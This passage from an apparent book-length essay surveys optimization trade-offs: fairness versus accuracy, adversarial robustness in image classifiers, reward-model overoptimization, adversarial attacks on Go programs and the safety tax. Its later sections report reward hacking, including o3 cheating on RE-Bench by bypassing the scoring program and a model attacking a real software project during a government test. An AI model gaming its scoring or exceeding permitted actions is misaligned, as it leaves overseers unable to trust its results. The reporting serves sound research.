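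The slack arose because the hospital's algorithm used predicted cost as a proxy for health needs, and cost is a better guide to need for white patients than for Black patients. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by cost instead of illness, they could no longer show that the algorithm had room to improve. It may have been close to the frontier for predicting cost, as its designers intended, while falling well short on the health needs the program existed to meet.

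Researchers can prove that there was slack by finding a single algorithm that improves one goal without worsening another. A failed search is much weaker evidence that there was none, because they may not have tried the right algorithms.

### Small losses in four public programs

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied programs that can help only a limited number of people. A Kansas county could offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose could not inspect all its apartment buildings every year, and El Salvador's education ministry could not support every student who might drop out. The researchers added a hypothetical program to help 1,000 classroom fundraising appeals, using public data so that others could check their work.

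Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of chosen cases that turned out to need help, and fairness by whether the program reached the same share of those in need in each group. Without correction, the models in Kansas reached a share of white people in need that was 50% higher than the share for other groups, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off score and tested the new lists on later data. This greatly reduced the disparities, and accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point.

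Such a small loss doesn't prove that there was slack. If the risk scores are right, a single cut-off picks the people most likely to need help, so any other list of the same length must include fewer of them. But people near the cut-off have nearly the same risk, so swapping some of them lowers accuracy only a little. Suppose a program with 500 places drops 50 people from one group whose risks run from 50% to 54%, and adds 50 from another whose risks run from 46% to 50%. About 26 of the people dropped need help, compared with about 24 of those added, so accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. The four programs may have been on the frontier, at a point where they could become fairer with very little loss of accuracy.

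Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger accuracy losses in programs that can help more people, since those programs must go further down the list to find the extra cases. They also expect larger losses where the data predict need much better in one group than in another.

### Equally accurate models

A model's accuracy determines how many mistakes it makes, but not who is harmed by them. Two models could each misjudge 100 of 1,000 loan applicants, with one spreading its mistakes evenly across groups and the other making most of them about one group. A developer who checks only accuracy could pick the less fair model by chance. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models that differ in such ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that these models can also give conflicting predictions about the same person.

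This matters in American law, which can hold a firm liable for refusing a less discriminatory policy that would serve its business equally well. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) asked how long a firm should search for such a policy in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. In their method, the firm retrains its model repeatedly with different random choices and keeps the version with the smallest gap between groups in, say, loan approvals. It stops when one more model would probably bring less benefit than it costs to train. They derived an upper limit on that benefit, which the firm could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, each extra model brought gains of only hundredths of a percent after about 60 had been trained, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

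The gains from retraining eventually run out. Suppose equally accurate models have gaps spread evenly between 4 and 8 percentage points. The expected gap is 6 points with one model, 4.4 with the best of nine and 4.07 with the best of 59, but retraining can never bring it below 4. A firm that stops there has used up the slack in one training procedure, but it could still gain by changing the data or the target. The hospital's algorithm improved because Auerbach and colleagues changed what it predicted. Retraining it with new random choices to predict cost might never have produced the same improvement.

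### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

An image classifier can fail completely after changes too small for people to notice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified 92.2% of new photographs correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Training the network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, raised its accuracy on attacked photographs to 41.9% but reduced its accuracy on unaltered ones to 79.6%.

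Tsipras and colleagues then constructed an artificial task in which no method can avoid such a loss. Each case is labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of thousands of weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. With 10,000 weak features and means of 0.03 and −0.03, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label over 99% of the time.

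An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, but can't reverse the strong feature. A classifier that relies on the average of the weak features is then wrong over 99% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Let *p* be 0.95, let *a* be a classifier's error rate on ordinary cases where the strong feature is right, and let *b* be its error rate on ordinary cases where that feature is wrong.

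1. The classifier's ordinary error rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.
2. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked case whose strong feature is right therefore looks like an ordinary case of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier can't tell these two cases apart, and an answer that is wrong for one is right for the other. So it gets the attacked case right with probability *b*. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked case whose strong feature is wrong right with probability *a*.
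4. Its accuracy under attack is therefore *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*. Since *p* is above one half, this is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times the ordinary error rate in step 1.

When *p* is 0.95, that multiple is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one with 99% ordinary accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the proof applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities.

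### Distances between real images

The proof works only if the attacker can make a typical case of one label look like a typical case of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this holds in four image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different categories were 0.212 apart, while the usual attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.031. In all four datasets, the smallest distance between categories was at least three times the attacker's limit, after they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

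A classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the categories are far enough apart. Suppose images from different categories always differ by at least 2*r*, and an attacker can change an image by less than *r*. The attacked image is then less than *r* from its own category and more than *r* from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest category is always right.

The perfect classifier would need a list of every image that could belong to each category, and nobody has one. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured samples, and the world may contain dogs that look more like cats than any in the data. Their result shows that the artificial task is a poor model of these datasets, but it doesn't provide a way to train the perfect classifier.

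It does suggest that the training methods were at fault. In tests on CIFAR-10, a network with adversarial training got 93% of attacked training images right but only 44% of attacked new ones. On a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to one robust method raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The version without dropout therefore had slack, since both kinds of accuracy could be improved at once.

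### Too little data

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available examples. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), by Raghunathan and colleagues, gives an artificial example in which robust training reduces accuracy when data are scarce, but the drop shrinks as data are added. The extra data don't need labels. In robust self-training, a method set out more generally in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), an ordinary model learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest, then a second model trains on all of them to resist attacks. This removed most of the drop in accuracy in the artificial example.

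Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend in real images. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially for handwritten digits, but it began to reduce accuracy as they added more examples. They were limited to the images in the original datasets, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. Later researchers used image generators to make hundreds of millions of additional images.

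How much data is enough to learn robustness remains unclear. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for some tasks a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but robustness takes more data.

### Progress since 2018

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the same limit on the attacker, 8 steps per pixel.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
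|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Tsipras and colleagues) | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Best model of 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Most robust model in *VanillaBench* (2026) | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best model on 500 million images, mostly synthetic. It was more accurate on ordinary photographs than the non-robust network of 2018 and withstood most attacks. As with car engines, gains over time can hide the trade-off. The later models were also tested against a tougher set of attacks, so the table understates the progress.

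Ordinary classifiers improved too, and the best now reach 99.5% accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones and found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson's model first, but the two are almost equally good.) Ordinary networks of a similar design reach about 95% or 96%, which puts the loss at about 2 points, compared with 12.6 in 2018. That comparison favors robust training, because only the robust model was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images.

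Accuracy losses are larger on harder datasets. The ten most robust models average 21 points below the best ordinary model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and 13 points below on the much larger ImageNet. Bunzel could match 184 of the robust models to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. Only two of them were more accurate than their match, both by about 0.4 points.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

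Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far the existing approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the results to a formula whose simplest form is

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where loss measures how badly the network does, *N* is its size and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. According to this formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

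Part of this ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model, and they often misclassified them too. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average score would be 90.5%. Based on their answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed what their labels described. In some, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else. Without those 727 images, the best model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score rises to 96.5%. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all of whom worked on the study.

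A ceiling on accuracy under attack also doesn't show that there is a trade-off, because a network at the ceiling might be no worse at ordinary photographs. To show that robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy, researchers would need a proof that covers the real distribution of images, as the proofs about rival fairness measures cover any pair of groups with different rates. Without such a proof, they could train robust and ordinary networks on the same data and see whether the difference in ordinary accuracy stops shrinking as data and computing power grow. Even if it did, a better training method might shrink it further, as dropout did.

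Anyone choosing an image classifier today must trade accuracy against robustness, whatever the cause of the trade-off, because nobody yet knows how to avoid it. An operator who expects few attacks may reasonably choose the more accurate model and accept that it has almost no protection against them.

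## How close trained AI systems come to the best score on their objective

Trained AI systems usually fall well short of the best possible score on their training objective. Go programs stronger than any human champion lose to opponents trained to exploit them, and learning agents often can't repeat their own best attempts. But even this far below the maximum, raising the score can still harm goods the objective leaves out. In experiments with language models, optimizing a proxy for reply quality eventually made the replies worse, although much higher proxy scores were still possible.

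Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward, a numerical score for its actions. The system's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. Researchers compare this policy with a reference policy, often the system before this training. The reward is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want, so a policy can earn a lot of reward in ways they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

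### Where proxy and true reward part

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises at first and then falls. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every policy is a point in space. The reachable points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random. Average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward rises fastest in one direction. The best policy is the reachable point farthest in that direction, and finding it is a linear program like the kitchen manager's.

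Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise while the policy is inside the solid. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose that on a flat map the proxy rises fastest due north and the true reward rises fastest 40 degrees west of north. Each step north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.77 to the true reward. The policy then reaches a wall and has to follow it 60 degrees east of north. Each step along the wall adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.17 from the true reward. If the wall had run 60 degrees west of north instead, each step would have added 0.5 to the proxy and 0.94 to the true reward.

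Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows only that the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are at most *θ* degrees apart. A step at an angle *φ* from the proxy's direction raises the proxy by cos *φ* times the original rate. That step could be as much as *φ* + *θ* degrees from the true reward's direction, so it could lower the true reward once *φ* + *θ* exceeds 90, which happens when cos *φ* is less than sin *θ*. The designer should therefore stop when each step raises the proxy by less than sin *θ* times the original rate. With *θ* at 40 degrees, that threshold is 0.64, so she stops at either wall, which avoids the loss at the first but misses the gain at the second.

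The experiments used small artificial worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the world.

On the two-dimensional map, no step from the first wall raises both the proxy reward and the true reward, so the policy has reached the Pareto frontier. With more dimensions, a falling true reward is weaker evidence that the policy is on the frontier. Suppose that, within a face, the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are 100 degrees apart. A step halfway between them would raise both rewards, but training on the proxy alone follows the proxy's direction, which lowers the true reward.

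A small error in the proxy can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an unpleasant step to reach a goal. Suppose the step has a reward of −1, the goal has a reward of 20, and the agent then waits 98 steps before it can try again. Each cycle takes 100 steps and earns 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the unpleasant step a reward of 1, because people value it as a means to the goal. The full cycle then earns a proxy reward of 0.21 per step, while staying at the unpleasant step earns 1. The best policy for the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Because the agent can visit the goal only rarely, the reachable set is very flat, and a slight change in the proxy's direction moves its best point to a different corner.

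### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people prefer. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they penalize the language model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, which is the model before this training. The divergence, measured in nats, is the average over the trained model's replies of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability after training and its probability before.

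The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealized version of training. If the objective is *λ* times the average proxy reward minus the divergence, with *λ* again as the optimization pressure, then the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × *e*^(*λ* × its proxy reward).

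Suppose 1% of the reference policy's replies score 5 and the rest score 0. With *λ* at 1, the best policy gives the high-scoring reply 60% of the time, so its average score is 3. Always giving that reply would score 5. A perfectly trained policy can therefore be far from the highest proxy score, because the penalty limits how far it moves from the reference policy.

A policy falls short of the best value of this objective by exactly its divergence from the best policy. To measure that shortfall, researchers need the average of *e*^(*λ* × reward) over the reference policy's replies. They can estimate this average by sampling when *λ* is small, but when *λ* is large, it depends mostly on replies so rare that a sample will probably miss them.

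### Choosing the best of *n* replies

Developers can also optimize without further training by generating *n* replies from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. If no two replies have the same score, the divergence from the reference policy depends only on *n*.

1. Let *u* be the share of the reference policy's replies that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random reply, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
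2. The best of *n* replies falls below a given *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *uⁿ*. The best reply is therefore *nuⁿ⁻¹* times as likely as a single reply to land near *u*.
3. The divergence is the average of ln(*nuⁿ⁻¹*), or ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. For the best of *n*, the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Choosing the best of 16 replies gives a divergence of 1.84 nats. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and no policy with the same divergence can average more than √(2 × 1.84), or 1.92. The method therefore gets about 92% of the gain that its divergence allows. More divergence allows much higher scores, since the best of 60,000 replies would average about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

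### Too much optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true goal as proxy scores rise. Human judgments are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of replies, and the researchers used these as proxies. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

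best of *n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. By the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the best replies come at 2 nats, selection to 8 nats leaves the gold reward no better than at the start. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

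Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but a larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same divergence. A divergence penalty worked much like stopping early, because it didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence.

These falls in gold reward don't show that the policies had reached the Pareto frontier. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-*n* for the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. Its best policy seems to have beaten the best-of-*n* peak on both scores, so best-of-*n* probably still had slack when its gold reward began to fall.

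Some newer methods train a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the gain from *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K* is at most

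*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Beyond that limit, allowing the policy more divergence can't help, and it risks making the replies worse.

They tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. The best gold reward rose roughly with the square root of ln *M*, although a plain ln *M* curve fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. In these experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the "true" reward is another model's score, which may have errors, and people might judge the selected replies differently.

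### The loss floor in pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a large body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token). Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people could have continued a text in several ways.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* divides a trained model's shortfall from the best possible one into three parts, which arise when the network is too small to represent the best predictor, when the data are too limited to identify it, and when training stops before finding the best network for those data. Researchers estimate the total shortfall by training many models and fitting the same kind of formula as for the robust image classifiers. In this formula, one part of the loss shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the data grow, and the rest stays constant.

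In 2022, DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models and used the project's results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too soon. The table shows what three fits imply for a model of Chinchilla's size. The last fit, from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), used 217 of the smaller runs.

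| Fit | Floor | Gap due to size | Gap due to data | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 2026 | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

A gap of 0.23 means that the model typically gave the right token about 20% less probability than the best predictor would have, and a gap of 0.12 means 11% less. The fits give similar estimates of the benefit of a larger model but almost entirely different ones of the benefit of more data.

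Even the newest estimate is uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that fit the data at least as well as the one a standard procedure returns. They extended these curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run in each of four data sets. At that scale, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

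A small average gap can also hide large failures. A gap of 0.16 nats per token could mean that the model's loss is slightly too high on every token, or that it is as low as possible on 99% of them and 16 nats too high on the rest.

### Superhuman programs that lose

In Go, designers want the program only to win, and the score measures exactly that. If players take each color equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games against any opponent. Researchers can therefore test how far a program is from perfect play by training a second program, an adversary, to beat it. The adversary's results give a lower limit on the shortfall, since a better adversary might win more.

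*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo, a leading Go program, by leading it to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. The attack works even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

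KataGo's developer then trained it on such positions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The training made the attack less effective, but if the two took each color equally often, KataGo still scored at least 6 percentage points below perfect play against this opponent.

### Better experience than policy

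*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average performance of an agent's learned policy with the agent's best past experience. In an environment without randomness, an agent could earn its best past score again by repeating the same actions. Berseth found that the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy's average performance, so the agents had found good sequences of actions but had not learned to reproduce them.

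The true gap to the optimum is at least this large, since the best attempt so far is rarely the best possible. But in environments with chance events, a high score may partly reflect luck, and the comparison would then exaggerate the gap. Rewarding agents for exploring, or giving them larger networks, widened the measured gap. More capable search therefore doesn't automatically bring a policy closer to the best score the search has found.

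### Failure through rare, huge errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a kind of failure that can occur even without a shortage of resources. The paper models the proxy reward as true value plus an error, and considers heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. An error above a million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ replies. A policy that produces such errors once in 100,000 replies raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats, because the two policies almost always behave alike. The penalty is therefore very small, and the true value barely changes. In the theorem about incomplete goals, by contrast, the omitted goods fall to their minimum levels.

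If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy under a weak enough penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true value, provided true value has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the reference policy would have written the best one less than once in 10⁵⁸⁰ attempts. Using that string in even 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy for a tiny gain in score, so a policy could not get huge scores from these reward models while staying close to the reference policy.

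However, light tails are not enough unless the error is also independent of true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so the average true value levels off at 1 however strongly we select for the proxy. In practice, replies that a reward model overrates probably differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so independence is a strong assumption.

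### A penalty that catches them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as optimization that leaves true reward below that of the reference policy. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation *r* under the reference policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)),

with each gain measured in that reward's standard deviations. To get *χ*², one takes how many times likelier the policy makes each combination of situation and action, averages this over the policy's own behavior, and subtracts 1. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and *χ*² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If *χ*² is 4, the bound allows it to fall by 0.375.

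The policy that made huge errors more likely has a *χ*² of about 100 million, because one outcome became 10 trillion times more likely. Kullback–Leibler divergence uses only the logarithm of that ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its choices. An insulin pump that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as before, but the patient's blood sugar can end up far from healthy.

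The table shows true reward in three simulations. The traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, *χ*² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

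In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. The policy without a penalty made its cars block the highway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

Policies trained on the true reward show roughly what was achievable. Compared with them, the penalized policies got about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in traffic and blood sugar, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that worked best according to the true reward, which a designer would not know.

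### Cheating by leading models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem in widely used models. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

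These rates measure how often a model cheats, not how close it comes to the best score. A model that alters its own score might get the maximum on one task and do badly on most others. A high rate of cheating is therefore not evidence that a model is a nearly perfect optimizer. It may only mean that cheating was the easiest way to raise the score, as cancelling the cleaning was for the kitchen manager.

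A small replication supports this reading. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all 10 runs when asked to speed up a training program. Clearer rules did not help, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced cheating to 3 runs in 10. The other seven looked like genuine attempts, so the model could at least have tried the task honestly under the original instructions.

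## What more capable AI does to the trade-off

More capable AI can benefit people even if it pursues an incomplete goal, because it expands what they can have. But it can also leave them worse off if the goal omits goods they can't do without and nothing stops those goods from falling. As language models have grown larger, they have often become both more helpful and less harmful, which suggests that the benefit from expanded possibilities has been strong so far. However, in a British government test in July 2026, one of the most capable models attacked a real software project to complete an exercise.

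### Three effects of capability

New abilities shift the frontier outward, as better engines did for cars. They also use up slack by finding waste that nobody had the time or knowledge to remove. Finally, they lower floors. For example, the kitchen manager who set aside an hour a day for cleaning to satisfy the inspector could learn to predict the visits and clean only on those days.

Many floors exist only because nobody has found a way past them. Turkey breeders got past one by using artificial insemination. One new ability can have all three effects at once, and higher output could come from any of them.

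### A budget four times as large

The recommender system has four goods: advertising revenue (*A*), quality of engagement (*B*), diversity (*C*) and community well-being (*D*). Suppose new technology raises the limit on the sum of their squares from 100 to 400, and the system still optimizes only for *A* and *B*. The system raises *A* and *B* to 14.1 each and leaves *C* and *D* at zero.

If utility is the sum of the four goods, it is now 28.3. The best state under the old budget, with 5 of each good, gave 20, so the designers do better with a crude proxy and the new technology than they could have done with a perfect proxy and the old technology. In general, maximizing a proxy that includes *J* of the *L* goods under a budget *R* gives a utility of √(*JR*), while the best state gives √(*LR*). A larger budget therefore makes up for the omitted goods once it has grown by a factor of *L*/*J*,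 which is 2 here. The ideal loss still grows, from 5.9 to 11.7, because the best state now gives 40.

Now suppose value is the product of the four goods, so that none is worth anything without the others. The old best state was worth 5⁴, or 625. Pursuing only *A* and *B* gives zero value at any budget, unless something keeps *C* and *D* above zero. The table shows the result of maximizing the proxy with the larger budget.

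| Floor under *C* and *D* | *A* and *B*, each | Sum of the goods | Product of the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.14 | 28.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.11 | 30.2 | 199 |
| 2 | 14.00 | 32.0 | 784 |

With the old budget and floors of 2, maximizing the proxy gave a product of 184. Quadrupling the budget raises the product to 784 if the floors stay at 2, but only to 199 if the same technology lowers the floors to 1.

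Even when total value is the sum of the goods, a growing budget may not make up for lower floors. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, each doubling of the budget adds about one unit of happiness. If beauty's floor drops by 10, the budget must grow about a thousandfold to compensate.

Most of what people value probably lies between these cases. Better videos can compensate a viewer for less variety, but more income can't compensate anyone for having no air. A richer world therefore does little to protect goods that people can't replace.

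### How fast the frontier moves in paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

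The index measures what agents can do, so it tracks the frontier, not how fast AI is using up slack. A firm that doesn't keep up gains slack. Suppose a firm buys 100 such projects at €1,000 each, and having an agent attempt one and checking the result costs €100. At the 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first costs €10,000 and leaves an average of 97.5 projects for people, for a total of €107,500. The firm is right to hire people for everything, which costs €100,000. At a 41.3% success rate, trying the agent first brings the total down to €68,700. A firm that still hires people for everything now has a Farrell score of 0.69 on its spending, although it works exactly as it did a year earlier.

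How quickly firms use this slack depends on how quickly they reorganize, which the index doesn't measure. In the Indian textile plants, managers' time was scarce, and useful practices rarely spread to other firms. Waste that persisted for lack of attention may disappear much faster than it did in those plants if AI agents can find it and reorganize the work themselves. Some workers could be worse off as a result, as some were in those plants.

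### Helpful and harmless together

Developers initially feared that making a language model safer would make it less useful, and called the loss an alignment tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple measures to make models helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes on people's judgments of their replies. After this training, small models did worse on standard language tests than before, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better.

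At any one size, the two goals still conflicted, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Later in 2022, another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI*, described a training method that used written principles and a model's criticism of its own replies. The method made replies less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Better training methods like this one use up slack, whereas larger models shift the frontier.

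These results are old, and training for advanced reasoning brought the tax back. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues took models already trained to reason step by step and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, direct refusals made them safest but hurt their reasoning most.

Other researchers soon reduced the loss. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and reported that safety improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by about 1%. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) limited how safety training could change the network and largely preserved its reasoning. Much of the original tax was therefore probably slack in the training method, as with the robust image classifiers that improved on both counts once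 researchers added dropout.

Gains on safety tests can also mislead, because they may mostly reflect greater capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' results on many standard tests into one capability score and compared it with their safety scores. Many safety tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, mostly tracked capability. On a safety test that penalizes knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse.

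A safety test that tracks capability may still measure something people want, such as fewer false statements. In that case the joint gain is real, but developers can't credit their safety work for it, because they would have got it anyway. The pattern is also little evidence about goods that no test covers. Models trained with more computing power may do better on several goods at once for the same reason that kitchens with more useful hours do.

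### Goals that are easy to measure

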